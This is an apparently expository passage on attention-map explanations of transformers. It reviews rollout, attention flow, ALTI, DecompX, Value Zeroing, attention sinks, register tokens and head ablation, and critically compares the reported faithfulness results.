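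Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest amount that could flow from the final position to each input token. In the example, each path carries as much as its narrowest pipe allows, so a and b both get $0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5$. In deeper networks, paths share pipes and the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm, whose running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length. *AtMan* (2023) rules it out for large language models for this reason.

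### An early test against two references

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer encoder to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the right answer is singular. On 2,000 test sentences, they compared the classification token's scores with two references. The first was blank-out, which replaces one word at a time with an unknown-word token and records the change in the probability of the correct answer. The second was the gradient with respect to the input. The table gives the mean Spearman correlations.

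| Map and reference | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, blank-out | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout, blank-out | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow, blank-out | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Raw, gradient | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Rollout, gradient | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Flow, gradient | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

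In the last layer, both corrections beat the raw map on both references. But raw attention in the first layer, where the positions still hold the input tokens, scores 0.69 on blank-out, almost as high as full rollout, and is only 0.01 behind it on gradients. Tracing clearly improves a late-layer map, but on this model it adds little to reading the first-layer map. The two references also rank the corrections differently, with rollout and flow level on blank-out but flow 0.07 ahead on gradients.

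The first column shows how much one special token can affect the correlation with blank-out. At layer 1, rollout halves the classification token's attention to every word and then adds 0.5 to the classification token's own score. This cannot change the order of the words, so the classification token's rank must explain the entire fall in correlation from 0.69 to 0.32. The token's share shrinks as rollout includes more layers, which may explain part of rollout's rise from 0.32 to 0.71. Scoring all the maps without the classification token would show how much of the rise it explains.

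Abnar and Zuidema's first success came from a small model trained on a single grammatical task. They also tested a larger model, DistilBERT, on 100 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, using just gradients as the reference. In the last layer, raw attention scored only 0.09, rollout 0.13 and flow 0.14.

### Replacing the attention weights

Later methods kept the chain but changed what goes into it. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) replaced the attention weights with vector lengths that account for the residual connection and the two normalisation steps in each layer, which rescale the vectors. They left out the feed-forward network, the part of a layer that transforms each position's vector separately. They used the gradient multiplied by the input as their reference. They added the components one by one in BERT models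 trained to classify sentiment (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain).

| What rollout chains | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, equal split (original rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured split | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, no residual connection | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths with residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
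| The same plus the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same plus both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Including the first normalisation causes the collapse in the fifth row, even though that normalisation is part of the model. Modarressi and colleagues found that a few very large weights in the first normalisation run opposite to those in the second, and suspect that the two normalisations partly cancel out. Including more of the model's computation can therefore make a map worse if it adds only one of two steps that offset each other.

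Chaining the layers itself improved agreement with the reference. On SST-2, GlobEnc's scores correlated with the reference at 0.41 for the last layer alone and at 0.77 when chained across layers. The first layer alone correlated at −0.47, so using only that layer, which worked for Abnar and Zuidema's small model, fails in BERT.

Ferrando and colleagues doubted that length was the right measure. A few dimensions with extreme values can dominate a vector's length, and length says nothing about direction. Their method, ALTI, asks how close each token's vector comes to the layer's output. If $T_i(x_j)$ is the part of the attention block's output $y_i$ that comes from position $j$, including the residual connection and first normalisation, then

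$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_k)\|_1\right)}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A vector that nearly reproduces the output gets a high score, and one that brings it no closer gets zero.

Their reference was deletion. They removed up to half of each text and measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For BERT on SST-2, the results were:

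| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 |
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 |

To isolate the effect of the local score, Ferrando and colleagues chained vector lengths and distances in the same way. Distances did better on both measures for all twelve combinations of model and dataset, which is good evidence that the choice of local score matters. They also tested BERT on the collection that Abnar and Zuidema drew their sentences from. Rollout had the lowest comprehensiveness of the eight methods (0.108, against 0.284 for the plain gradient), so its early success did not extend to a larger model, even on the same kind of task.

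### Carrying vectors to the prediction

Any chain of single numbers loses information. If a word reaches the final position by two paths, and the vectors it sends along them are opposite, the word contributes nothing, but rollout adds the two paths together. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by splitting the vector at every position into one part per input token and carrying the parts through the layers:

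$$x_i^l = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}^l$$

The feed-forward network is hard to decompose because it applies a nonlinear function, so applying that function to each part and adding the results doesn't give the true output. For each dimension, DecompX replaces the curve with a straight line from the origin to the point the model reached. The parts then add up to the true output, although other ways of dividing it would too. Finally, DecompX passes the parts through the classifier, so each word gets a positive or negative share of each class's score.

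The test again used deletion, this time replacing the top-ranked words with a mask token and averaging the drop in the predicted class's probability over several masking levels. On SST-2, the average drop was 0.627 for DecompX, 0.416 for ALTI and 0.307 for GlobEnc.

Most of this gain comes from the classifier step. Without it, DecompX's score on SST-2 drops to 0.288, below both rivals. It still beats ALTI on two of the four datasets (e.g. 0.591 against 0.515 on MNLI) and loses on the other two. These results show how much a method improves when it targets the class being explained, which raw attention, rollout and ALTI don't do. Carrying whole vectors is sounder in principle, but the results don't show that it beats a good method that chains single numbers.

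### Zeroing one value vector at a time

Value Zeroing, the method of *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), builds its map from single-layer interventions. It sets token $j$'s value vector to zero in all heads, recomputes the layer and measures how far the output at each position $i$ moves in cosine distance. The attention weights stay fixed because the queries and keys do not change. The output is measured after the normalisation steps and the feed-forward network, so the score includes their effects without approximation. Rollout then combines the layer maps into one map across all layers.

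The researchers tested Value Zeroing on sentences in which a single cue word decides whether a hidden word should be, say, "do" or "does". In every layer of BERT, Value Zeroing gave the cue word more weight than the other maps did, while raw attention did worse than random scores. This is a check on plausibility, but a strong one, because the cue is the only evidence for the right answer. In a second check, a separate classifier tended to distinguish singular from plural better in layers with more weight on the cue (rank correlation 0.65).

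Faithfulness was tested by correlation with blank-out. In BERT fine-tuned on the task, the correlations were 0.31 for Value Zeroing, 0.19 for ALTI, −0.07 for chained raw attention and −0.09 for GlobEnc. Even the highest correlation, for Value Zeroing, was weak.

### When the reference decides the ranking

In the DecompX paper, Modarressi and colleagues tested Value Zeroing by masking many words at once, and it did poorly. They attribute its earlier success to the blank-out test, which removes one word at a time and so underrates words that can stand in for one another. Value Zeroing also removes one token at a time and may underrate the same words. This explanation is plausible but not established because, as Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge, the second test also used a different model, RoBERTa, and different tasks.

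Gradients and the blank-out test also disagree about GlobEnc's components. On SST-2, adding the residual connection to vector lengths raised the correlation with gradients from 0.44 to 0.73. In the blank-out test on fine-tuned BERT, the same addition lowered the correlation from 0.14 to −0.05. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* argues that such scores let a position's own vector dominate, although that vector already contains context from earlier layers. The tasks differed here too, so comparing the scores with both references on the same sentences would be a fairer test.

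A cleaner reversal appears when only the order of masking changes, with the same model and data. The table gives the DecompX paper's results for the average drop in probability for BERT on MNLI.

| Method | Most important words masked (higher is better) | Least important words masked (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 0.703 | 0.104 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.579 | 0.203 |
| Gradient times input | 0.544 | 0.164 |
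| ALTI | 0.515 | 0.191 |
| GlobEnc | 0.498 | 0.205 |

Integrated Gradients scores better than ALTI in the left column and worse in the right one. The left column also contradicts the order that Ferrando and colleagues found on their datasets, which did not include MNLI. DecompX ranks first in both columns, so its rank doesn't depend on the order of masking.

Using gradients as the only reference also penalizes any method that improves on them, because the method must disagree with them somewhere and every disagreement counts as an error. GlobEnc agreed closely with the gradient times the input, and the two scored almost the same in the masking test on SST-2 (0.307 and 0.310), but ALTI scored higher than both.

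### Decoder-only language models

Most of today's large language models are decoders, whose tokens cannot attend to later ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout and flow would favour the first tokens in such models unless one corrects for how many tokens each position can see. An attention sink makes the bias much stronger. The first token attends only to itself, so any weight that reaches its position in the chain stays there. If every later token puts a share $s$ of its attention on the first one, the weight left for all other tokens after $L$ layers is

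$$(1 - s/2)^L$$

With $s = 0.7$, this is 7.5% after six layers and about one millionth after 32.

Real models behave much like this. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) plots rollout for six models, including the decoders Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma2-2B and Llama3.2-3B. The weight is concentrated on a few unimportant tokens, and the maps of different sentences are hard to tell apart. A map that barely changes with the text cannot do much better than a position-only control. But the evidence is visual and includes no comparison of rollout with ablation.

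*AtMan* tests rollout on decoders, but against human annotations rather than ablation. It adapts rollout to text generation and measures how well the resulting maps locate the annotated answer in a passage. Mean average precision was 23.1 for rollout and 73.7 for the paper's own method, which manipulates attention and observes the effect on the output. On images, rollout produced large artefacts at the last two patches rather than the first, possibly because of the restriction on which tokens can attend to which.

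The choice of ablation again determines whether rollout is wrong to rank the sink first. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* disabled a few dimensions of the language model's sink token, which reduced every reported score on one benchmark to zero. That result would support ranking the sink first, but it doesn't test how rollout orders the remaining tokens.

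Someone who wants that order can drop the sink, but the result depends on whether they do so before or after chaining. If $s = 0.7$ and the sink's column is dropped after chaining, attention to the other tokens accounts for 23% of what remains in each layer, and the residual connection for 77%. Dropping the column from every layer and rescaling before chaining restores the equal split. In the example with words a and b, a change of about this size reversed their order. Dropping the sink after chaining seems the better default, because it does not restore idle heads to full strength. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this for deeper layers, where switching off heads with strong sinks did less damage.

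Deletion tests on decoders also need to control how much text they remove. Some keep each token with a probability that depends on its score, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that methods with different average scores then keep different amounts of text. It rescales every method's scores so that the expected share of text kept is the same. This matters for rollout, where one token can hold nearly all the weight.

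The way words are removed affects faithfulness estimates even for explanations that aren't traced through layers. *ICE* (2026) tests attention and gradient explanations on seven language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, with two ways of removing words. Deletion gave higher estimates of faithfulness than the other method on short film reviews, but lower estimates on long reviews for most models. A rollout that passes a deletion test on short texts would therefore need a second test on long texts, with another kind of removal.

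## What if the correction changes the model itself?

Value weighting and rollout leave the model unchanged, but other corrections edit or retrain it. Anyone who offers the resulting map as an explanation of the original model must show that it describes the behaviour in question better than the raw map does, and must also show that the change to the model preserved that behaviour.

### What has to stay the same

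Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose a photograph shows a bus with its route number on the front and side. The original model reads the number on the front and the edited model reads the one on the side, and both answer "42" with probability 0.95. Covering the front lowers the original model's probability to 0.40 but leaves the edited model's at 0.95. A perfect map of the edited model would therefore highlight the number on the side, which doesn't explain the original model's answer.

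Let $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ be the probabilities that the original and the edited model give to the original answer on image $x$, and let $x\setminus S$ be the image without the tokens in $S$. The effects of removing $S$ differ between the models by

$$[f(x)-f(x\setminus S)]-[g(x)-g(x\setminus S)] = [f(x)-g(x)]-[f(x\setminus S)-g(x\setminus S)]$$

Comparing the models on intact images measures only $f(x)-g(x)$. The experimenter also has to compare them on images with tokens missing.

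If the edited model will replace the original, the corrected map only has to describe the edited model, and the ablations should be done on that model. But the raw and corrected maps then have different reference signals, so the corrected map may score higher simply because the edited model is easier to describe.

### Editing the keys of visual sinks

Zhang and colleagues studied sinks among the image tokens of ten vision-language models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma-4 and Pixtral families. Their main test set was V*, which has 191 questions about small details in large photographs, with a box around each object asked about. They count an image token as a sink if it lies outside the box and gets at least 100 times the attention it would get if the question's attention were spread evenly over the image. An image in Qwen3-VL-8B has about 3,300 tokens, and about four of them receive 66%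 of the attention on the image in the layer where sinks are strongest. Most of the sink tokens were still sinks when a generic prompt replaced the question.

The language model's own sink, usually the first text token, has a key that attracts almost every query. Zhang and colleagues tested whether image sinks have keys that point the same way. If $k_j$ is the key of image token $j$, $k_t$ the key of the text sink and $\bar k$ the average image key, their measure is the centred cosine

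$$\tilde c_j = \cos(k_j-\bar k,\ k_t-\bar k)$$

averaged over heads. In all seven models with strong sinks, a randomly chosen sink had a higher centred cosine than a randomly chosen ordinary token at least 99% of the time. For the length of the hidden vector, which earlier work used to find sinks, the figure was only 25% in the worst case. Even 99% can leave many false alarms among a thousand tokens, though. In Gemma-4-E2B, only 7% of the tokens that the cosine ranked highest were sinks.

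Zhang and colleagues also changed the keys directly, on 20 images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the text sink's direction from the aligned keys cut those tokens' share of the image attention from 68% to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66%. Giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key raised their share from zero to 97%. These results are good evidence that a key's direction makes its token attract attention, but they don't show whether the model uses what the token supplies.

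The correction applies the same idea in every layer. It flags image tokens whose centred cosine exceeds 0.5 and changes their keys to

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \left(\langle k_j,\hat u\rangle - \operatorname{median}_{j'}\langle k_{j'},\hat u\rangle\right)\hat u$$

where $\hat u$ is the text sink's key scaled to length one and the median runs over all image tokens. If more than 2% of the image tokens pass the threshold, the layer stays unedited. Suppose a sink's key has a component of 6 along $\hat u$, the median is 0.5, and a query's dot product with $\hat u$, divided by $\sqrt d$, is 1. The edit lowers the sink's score by 5.5, so its weight before normalisation shrinks by a factor of $e^{5.5}$, or about 245.

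In Pixtral-12B, moving a key's component along $\hat u$ to zero reduced the sink's share only from 49% to 25%, while moving it to the median reduced the share to zero. The model's image keys as a group point away from the text sink, so a key with no component along $\hat u$ still stands out.

In the four models with strong sinks and ordinary attention in every layer, the text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, while attention on the target box stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues conclude that image sinks "borrow" attention from the text sink. Much of this result could follow from the softmax alone, because lowering one token's score multiplies all the other weights in that row by the same factor. Most of the freed attention therefore goes to whichever token already has the most.

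The target therefore moves up the ranking mainly because the sinks above it are gone. Zhang and colleagues tested whether dropping the sinks from the raw map could replace editing the model. They removed every image token with more than 100 times the uniform share of attention. Averaged over the upper half of Qwen3-VL-8B's layers, the top remaining token was in the box on 20% of images, compared with 45% after the key edit and none in the raw map. A lower threshold did worse because it also removed tokens on the target.

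These masks identified sinks by the size of the attention weights, while the edit identified them by the direction of the keys. A fairer comparison would drop exactly the tokens that the key test flags. If that worked as well as the edit, the key test would provide a read-out correction, and nobody would have to prove that an altered model behaves like the original.

### What the edit does to the answers

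The table shows the results on V*. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the edited model's probabilities for the first answer token differ from the original model's, and is zero if they are identical. The second column shows the share of images whose most-attended image token lies in the target box, averaged over several layers.

| Model | Top token in box, before / after | Accuracy, before / after | Same answer | KL |
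|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% / 47% | 73% / 73% | 99% | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% / 41% | 73% / 73% | 98% | 0.003 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% / 72% | 71% / 68% | 94% | 0.001 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% / 16% | 50% / 50% | 97% | 0.002 |
| InternVL3-8B | 59%, hardly edited | 70% / 71% | 97% | 0.001 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 60% / 59% | 64% / 61% | 93% | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28% / 23% | 68% / 61% | 81% | 0.039 |
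| Gemma-4-12B | 1% / 0% | 68% / 65% | 85% | 0.531 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0% / 0% | 44% / 44% | 96% | 0.031 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0% / 0% | 39% / 36% | 78% | 0.132 |

In the first four models, the edit changes the map sharply but the answers very little. In InternVL3-8B, the edit flags less than one token per image, yet 3% of the answers still changed, which gives a rough idea of the background noise. But the edit does have a small real effect. Zhang and colleagues followed the KL along the written reasoning of InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B, and it stayed at a few thousandths per token, about ten times the difference caused by changing only the numerical routine.

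One explanation for the stable answers is that the sinks' value vectors add little to the attention output. In these four models, the sinks hold 29% to 77% of the image attention in the layer where they are strongest, but the length of their summed contribution is only 3% to 16% of the attention output's length. That contribution also points in much the same direction as the text sink's.

A small KL is still weak evidence that the effects of removing tokens have stayed the same. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any answer's probability to at most $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$, so an average KL of 0.004 allows an average change of up to 0.045. A change of that size hardly matters for accuracy, but removing one of 3,300 image tokens may well have a smaller effect. The edit could therefore change the ranking of tokens by importance even where it preserves nearly every answer.

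### Where the edit changes behaviour

Gemma-4 is the clearest exception. Most of its layers use a sliding window, which lets a token attend only to a limited number of the text and image tokens before it. The question comes after about 1,080 image tokens, so in these layers it cannot attend to the text sink at the start. A few image tokens take the text sink's place and receive 63% to 81% of the image attention. Their value vectors have ordinary length, and together they contribute a vector at least as long as the layer's entire attention output (other contributions partly cancel it). Editing their keys changed the model's output, with a KL of up to 0.531, and did not clean up the map.

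To check this account, Zhang and colleagues shrank the images until the whole prompt fitted inside the window. Between 37% and 49% of the question's attention moved to the text before the image, and attention on the strongest image token fell to between a fifth and a third of its former level. This supports the idea that image sinks are substitutes, although shrinking an image also removes detail. Zhang and colleagues say that Gemma-4 reads its sinks, but the sinks' contribution could be large and still be nearly the same for every image. Replacing that contribution with its average over many images would show whether it carries information about the particular image.

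The effect also depends on the questions. On the 4K version of HR-Bench, another set of high-resolution images, the edit produced a KL of at most 0.002 in the Gemma-4 models. Zhang and colleagues have not determined why this result differs from the one on V*. An edit that preserves behaviour on one dataset may therefore change it on another.

The two smallest models, with about 2 billion parameters each, have only weak sinks on V*, so they had little to gain from the edit. It harmed Qwen3-VL-2B. In layer 2, the edit flagged tokens only weakly aligned with the text sink, and moving their keys to the median created a new sink with nearly 1,000 times the uniform share of attention. Accuracy on HR-Bench 4K fell from 71% to 57% and a quarter of the answers changed, although the KL was just 0.017, so agreement between answers is worth reporting alongside KL. When the edit skipped the first quarter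 of the layers, accuracy on V* was 65%, about the same as the 66% from a second run without the edit.

### Boxes, crops and pruning

The share of images whose top token falls in the box measures plausibility, and it depends heavily on the layer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the raw map from the best single layer had its top token in the box on 80% of images. Finding that layer requires the boxes, so someone without them could not rely on this method.

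A second test used the map to choose a crop. When the model became uncertain while reasoning, Zhang and colleagues cut the most-attended window out of the original image and inserted it as a second image. They took the cleaned map from a separate pass through the edited model, while the unedited model wrote the answer. Across 28 combinations of model and benchmark, crops from the cleaned map raised accuracy by an average of 4.1 points, compared with 2.9 points for crops from the raw map. The difference came from the models with strong sinks. The cleaned map did significantly better than the raw map in seven combinations and never significantly worse.

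This is good evidence that the cleaned map is useful, but weaker evidence of what the model used for its first answer. On the 8K version of HR-Bench, Qwen3-VL initially receives only about a third of the pixels, and the crop adds detail missing from that first input. Such a crop may help because the original answer did not depend on that detail. Accuracy is also an imprecise measure of where the crop lands. On V*, crops in Qwen3-VL-8B contained the centre of the target 90% of the time with the cleaned map and 22% with the raw map, but accuracy rose by 3.7 and 2.1 points respectively, or seven and four questions.

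The closest thing to a removal test was a pruning experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B. From one layer onwards, it kept only the half or quarter of image tokens that received the most attention, ranked by either the raw or the cleaned map. Accuracy was 73% in every setting, and all the answers agreed. Dropping the sinks did no harm, but neither did dropping most of the other tokens, so the test was too easy to tell the two maps apart. The model may already have copied what it needed into the text tokens.

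None of these experiments directly tests whether the cleaned map predicts the effect of removing image tokens. An experimenter could divide each image into 64 blocks, hide one block at a time in the unedited model from the first layer on, and record how much the log-probability of the model's original answer falls. They could then sum the cleaned map, and the raw map without the flagged tokens, over the same blocks and compare how well each predicts these drops. Repeating the removals in the edited model would show whether the edit had changed which blocks matter.

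### Moving the attention instead

Other researchers treat the attention on visual sinks as misplaced. The method in *See What You Are Told* (2025) moves attention from the sinks to the remaining image tokens. Zhang and colleagues used a version of it in the experiment mentioned earlier, where more attention on the target did not improve accuracy. In Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, this version also disturbed the output more than the key edit did, with a KL of 0.01 to 0.09 and agreement of 89% to 97%. The redistributed map looks better because the experimenter moved the attention. The flat accuracy suggests that a shortage of attention on the object was not limiting these models.

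*RAR* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related change improves answers. The paper argues that training driven mainly by text turns some heads into "sink heads", which attend to meaningless background. Its method keeps the heads that focus on relevant image regions and thins out the sink heads, while a shared head preserves global context. The paper reports substantial gains across 20 benchmarks and 10.3% faster inference. Better answers are a good reason to use the modified model, but they also mean that it no longer behaves like the original, so its maps cannot explain mistakes that only the original makes.

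*To Sink or Not to Sink* (2026) proposes a third view, that some visual sinks carry meaning. If so, removing them from the map would delete real evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that the sinks in Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral contribute little, which counts against this view for those models. Their findings leave the question open for Gemma-4.

The origin of a sink may also matter. Another 2026 paper, *When Sinks Help or Hurt*, distinguishes sinks that arise in the vision encoder, the network that first processes the image, from those that arise in the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but have different language models, and sinks account for 2% of the image attention in one and 24% in the other. This suggests that the sinks in that family come from the language model. Sinks from a vision encoder could be more informative, since the high-norm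 patches that Darcet and colleagues found there contain information about the whole image.

### Register tokens trained with the model

Register tokens are meant to take over the role of those patches. Darcet and colleagues trained three kinds of vision transformer, DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, with and without them. A single register removed the visible artefacts, and they used four in their main experiments. High-norm patches disappeared from the output, and the models performed about as well as before. In DINOv2, for example, ImageNet accuracy went from 84.3% to 84.8%.

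They also tested LOST, an algorithm that finds objects by comparing the features of patches. With registers, its success rate on a standard set of photographs rose from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% for OpenCLIP. Here LOST uses the model's features, not its attention map, so the result is stronger evidence about the features than about the map's faithfulness.

The network with registers is trained separately and has its own weights, so similar accuracy doesn't show that it relies on the same patches as the network without them. Two networks trained without registers could also rely on different patches, so a fair comparison would include a second one. If the effects of removing the same patches differed as much between those two networks as between the networks with and without registers, the registers would not explain the difference. Lappe and Giese found that information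 bypasses the patches in large models with registers, which is another reason to measure these effects before trusting the cleaner map.

### Registers added without training

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues kept the original weights in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025). They traced the high-norm patches to a few neurons in the feed-forward networks, which they call register neurons. To find them, they averaged each neuron's activation at the high-norm positions over many images and took the neurons with the highest averages. They used ten in one version of OpenCLIP and 45 in DINOv2. They then added an empty token to the input, copied each register neuron's highest activation to that token, and set the neuron's activation to zero at every other position. The high norms moved to the new token, and the specks disappeared from the map. The same operation on random neurons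 had little effect.

The edit left average performance almost unchanged. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%, and a vision-language model's average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. However, a model's answers to individual questions can change even when its average doesn't, so measuring agreement and KL would be useful here too.

When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero everywhere instead of moving their activations, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20%. The model therefore needs the high-norm activations, but they don't have to be on any particular patch of the image.

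The other intervention used images with misleading text over an object, such as the name of a different object. This text made the tested model, CLIP, choose the wrong label 50.5% of the time. Moving the high-norm activations onto the patches with the text cut this to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the text (7.6%). A patch with these activations apparently loses its local content. If so, a bright speck on a patch of sky is poor evidence that the model used the sky, which is a good reason to remove the speck from a map of image regions.

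But neither intervention tests whether the remaining map ranks the other patches correctly. To test this, Jiang and colleagues compared the maps with outlines of the objects, using intersection over union (the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover). The score rose from 34.7% to 40.0% for OpenCLIP and from 38.3% to 38.9% for DINOv2. A separately trained DINOv2 with registers scored only 33.9%, but it classified 91.4% of pixels correctly, against 87.6% for the original. Registers can therefore improve the map on one measure of plausibility and worsen it on another.

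Jiang and colleagues also show an example in which the cleaned map of a vision-language model highlights the wrong person after a question about "the man closest to us". They present this as a clearer view of the model's behaviour, which is plausible. Hiding that person and checking whether the answer changes would test it. The added register leaves the weights unchanged, so an experimenter could run this test with and without it and compare the results image by image.

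### Registers across architectures

The evidence for registers is also more mixed than the first results suggested. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) reproduced many of the findings on DINOv2's largest version but found that a patch in DINOv2-L can receive unusually high attention without having a high norm. The absence of high norms therefore doesn't show that the attention map is clean.

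They also found high-norm tokens in small models, although Darcet and colleagues had linked them to large ones. In hierarchical vision transformers, which process an image at several resolutions, these tokens can have a different role. A simple classifier given one high-norm token from PVT-b2 always identified the token's position, but recognised the object in the picture less often than one given an ordinary token (63.5% against 69.3%). DINOv2 shows the reverse pattern. Removing these tokens from the map, assuming they contain no local information, could therefore discard something the model uses. However, such classifiers show only what information a token contains, and testing whether the model uses it would require an intervention.

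Baxevanakis and colleagues tested registers only in DINOv2, because no pretrained versions with registers were available for the other models. They judged the maps by eye. Accuracy was slightly higher with registers at all four model sizes, for example 86.8% instead of 86.1% for DINOv2-L. The strongest evidence from interventions on registers is therefore still about where high-norm activations occur and what they do, and it doesn't establish whether the cleaned map predicts the effect of removing patches.

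### Training the map to match a mask

*CAMAL* changes the model more directly, by rewarding it during training for a map that matches the outline of the object. Its "attention" is a Grad-CAM heatmap, which combines a layer's features with the gradient of the class score, and not a table of attention weights. The same problem would arise with attention weights, though. If $\alpha$ is the average heatmap value inside the outline and $\beta$ the average outside it, training minimises

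$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda(\beta-\alpha)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. On photographs of pets, the heatmaps of a vision transformer trained this way overlapped the outlines by 80.2%. The overlap was only 3.2% for a rival method, which guided training with regions that another model, CLIP, had picked out. This shows that the training worked, but overlap is close to what the training rewards, so it is not independent evidence that the heatmap is faithful.

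The removal and insertion tests are more informative. Averaged over all models and datasets, the area under the removal curve was 39% lower than for the CLIP-guided method, and the area under the insertion curve was 35.3% higher. *CAMAL* reports similar trends against models trained without any guidance. Besides the flaws described earlier, these tests have another problem here because each heatmap is tested on its own model, and the models can behave quite differently. With the new training, one network's accuracy on breast ultrasound images rose from 71.9% to 83.8%, while a vision transformer's accuracy on the pets fell from 86.6% to 84.0%.

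Suppose an old model recognises boats by the water, which fills 60% of the image, and a new model recognises them by the hull, which fills 10%. Each model's heatmap highlights exactly the pixels it uses, and each model's confidence falls in proportion to the share of those pixels deleted. Deleting the highlighted pixels first gives an average confidence of 0.30 for the old model and 0.05 for the new one. The deletion score improves greatly because the new model relies on a smaller region, although both heatmaps are perfectly accurate.

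Deleting pixels in the same fixed order in both models would show whether the improvement comes from a change in the model. When the hull's outline is deleted first and the remaining pixels follow in random order, the score falls from 0.55 in the old model to 0.05 in the new one, where lower is better. Because the order is the same, the whole improvement comes from the model. If someone uses the new heatmap to explain the old model, it scores 0.55, compared with 0.30 for the raw heatmap, so the correction has made that explanation worse.

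## Can ablation tell which heads' maps to trust?

Any map that combines several heads depends on how much weight each head gets, even when the model stays the same. One way to set the weights is to switch off one head at a time and give more weight to the heads whose removal worsens the model's answer most. But this scores each head as a whole, so it cannot show whether a head's map is right about individual tokens. Fitting the weights to the effects of removing tokens suits a map better, but makes the result harder to test fairly.

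### One number per head

Zero ablation of a head removes its output $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j$ at every query position $i$ and gives a single number, the fall in the answer's log-probability. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on token a and 0.2 on b, but a's projected value vector is zero, so everything the head adds comes from b. If ablating the head lowers the log-probability by 2, the head matters, but its map ranks the wrong token first. Ablation can't reveal this error, because the fall would be the same if the same output had come from a.

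Head scores can still change the order of tokens in a combined map. Suppose head 1 gives 0.7 to a and 0.3 to b, while head 2 gives 0.2 to a and 0.8 to b. The plain average is 0.45 for a and 0.55 for b. If switching off head 1 lowers performance by 0.9 and switching off head 2 lowers it by 0.1, weighting the maps by these effects gives 0.65 for a and 0.35 for b. Whether this order is better depends on how accurately the effects are measured and how informative the important heads' maps are.

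### Removing the wrong quantity

Code can easily ablate the wrong thing. An attention layer concatenates its heads' outputs into one vector and multiplies it by the output matrix, which mixes them. For example, suppose two heads output $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 1$, and the output matrix turns them into $(h_1 + h_2,\ h_1 - h_2) = (4, 2)$. Removing head 1 before the mixing leaves $(1, -1)$. Setting the first number to zero after the mixing leaves $(0, 2)$, which still contains part of head 1 and has lost part of head 2.

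Juli Huang found this mistake in an existing program and measured its effects in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* In the main task, GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, read four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. The correct and mistaken ablations gave the heads almost unrelated scores (Pearson correlation 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no overlap.

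The two methods disagreed by an average of 0.067 per head, in natural-log units of probability. This is about a sixth of the effect of the most important heads, 0.412, although Huang calls the two comparable. It is still more than twice the average effect of heads drawn at random, 0.029.

Accuracy is a poor measure of these effects. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the sums in a second task, simple addition. Accuracy cannot fall below 0%, and when it is near 100%, removing a useful head may not change the model's first choice. The log-probability of the right answer still changes in both cases. In the copying task it averaged −0.83, a probability of about 0.44. Removing one of the top five heads lowered it by 0.412 on average, to a probability of about 0.29, at which the right word can easily remain the first choice.

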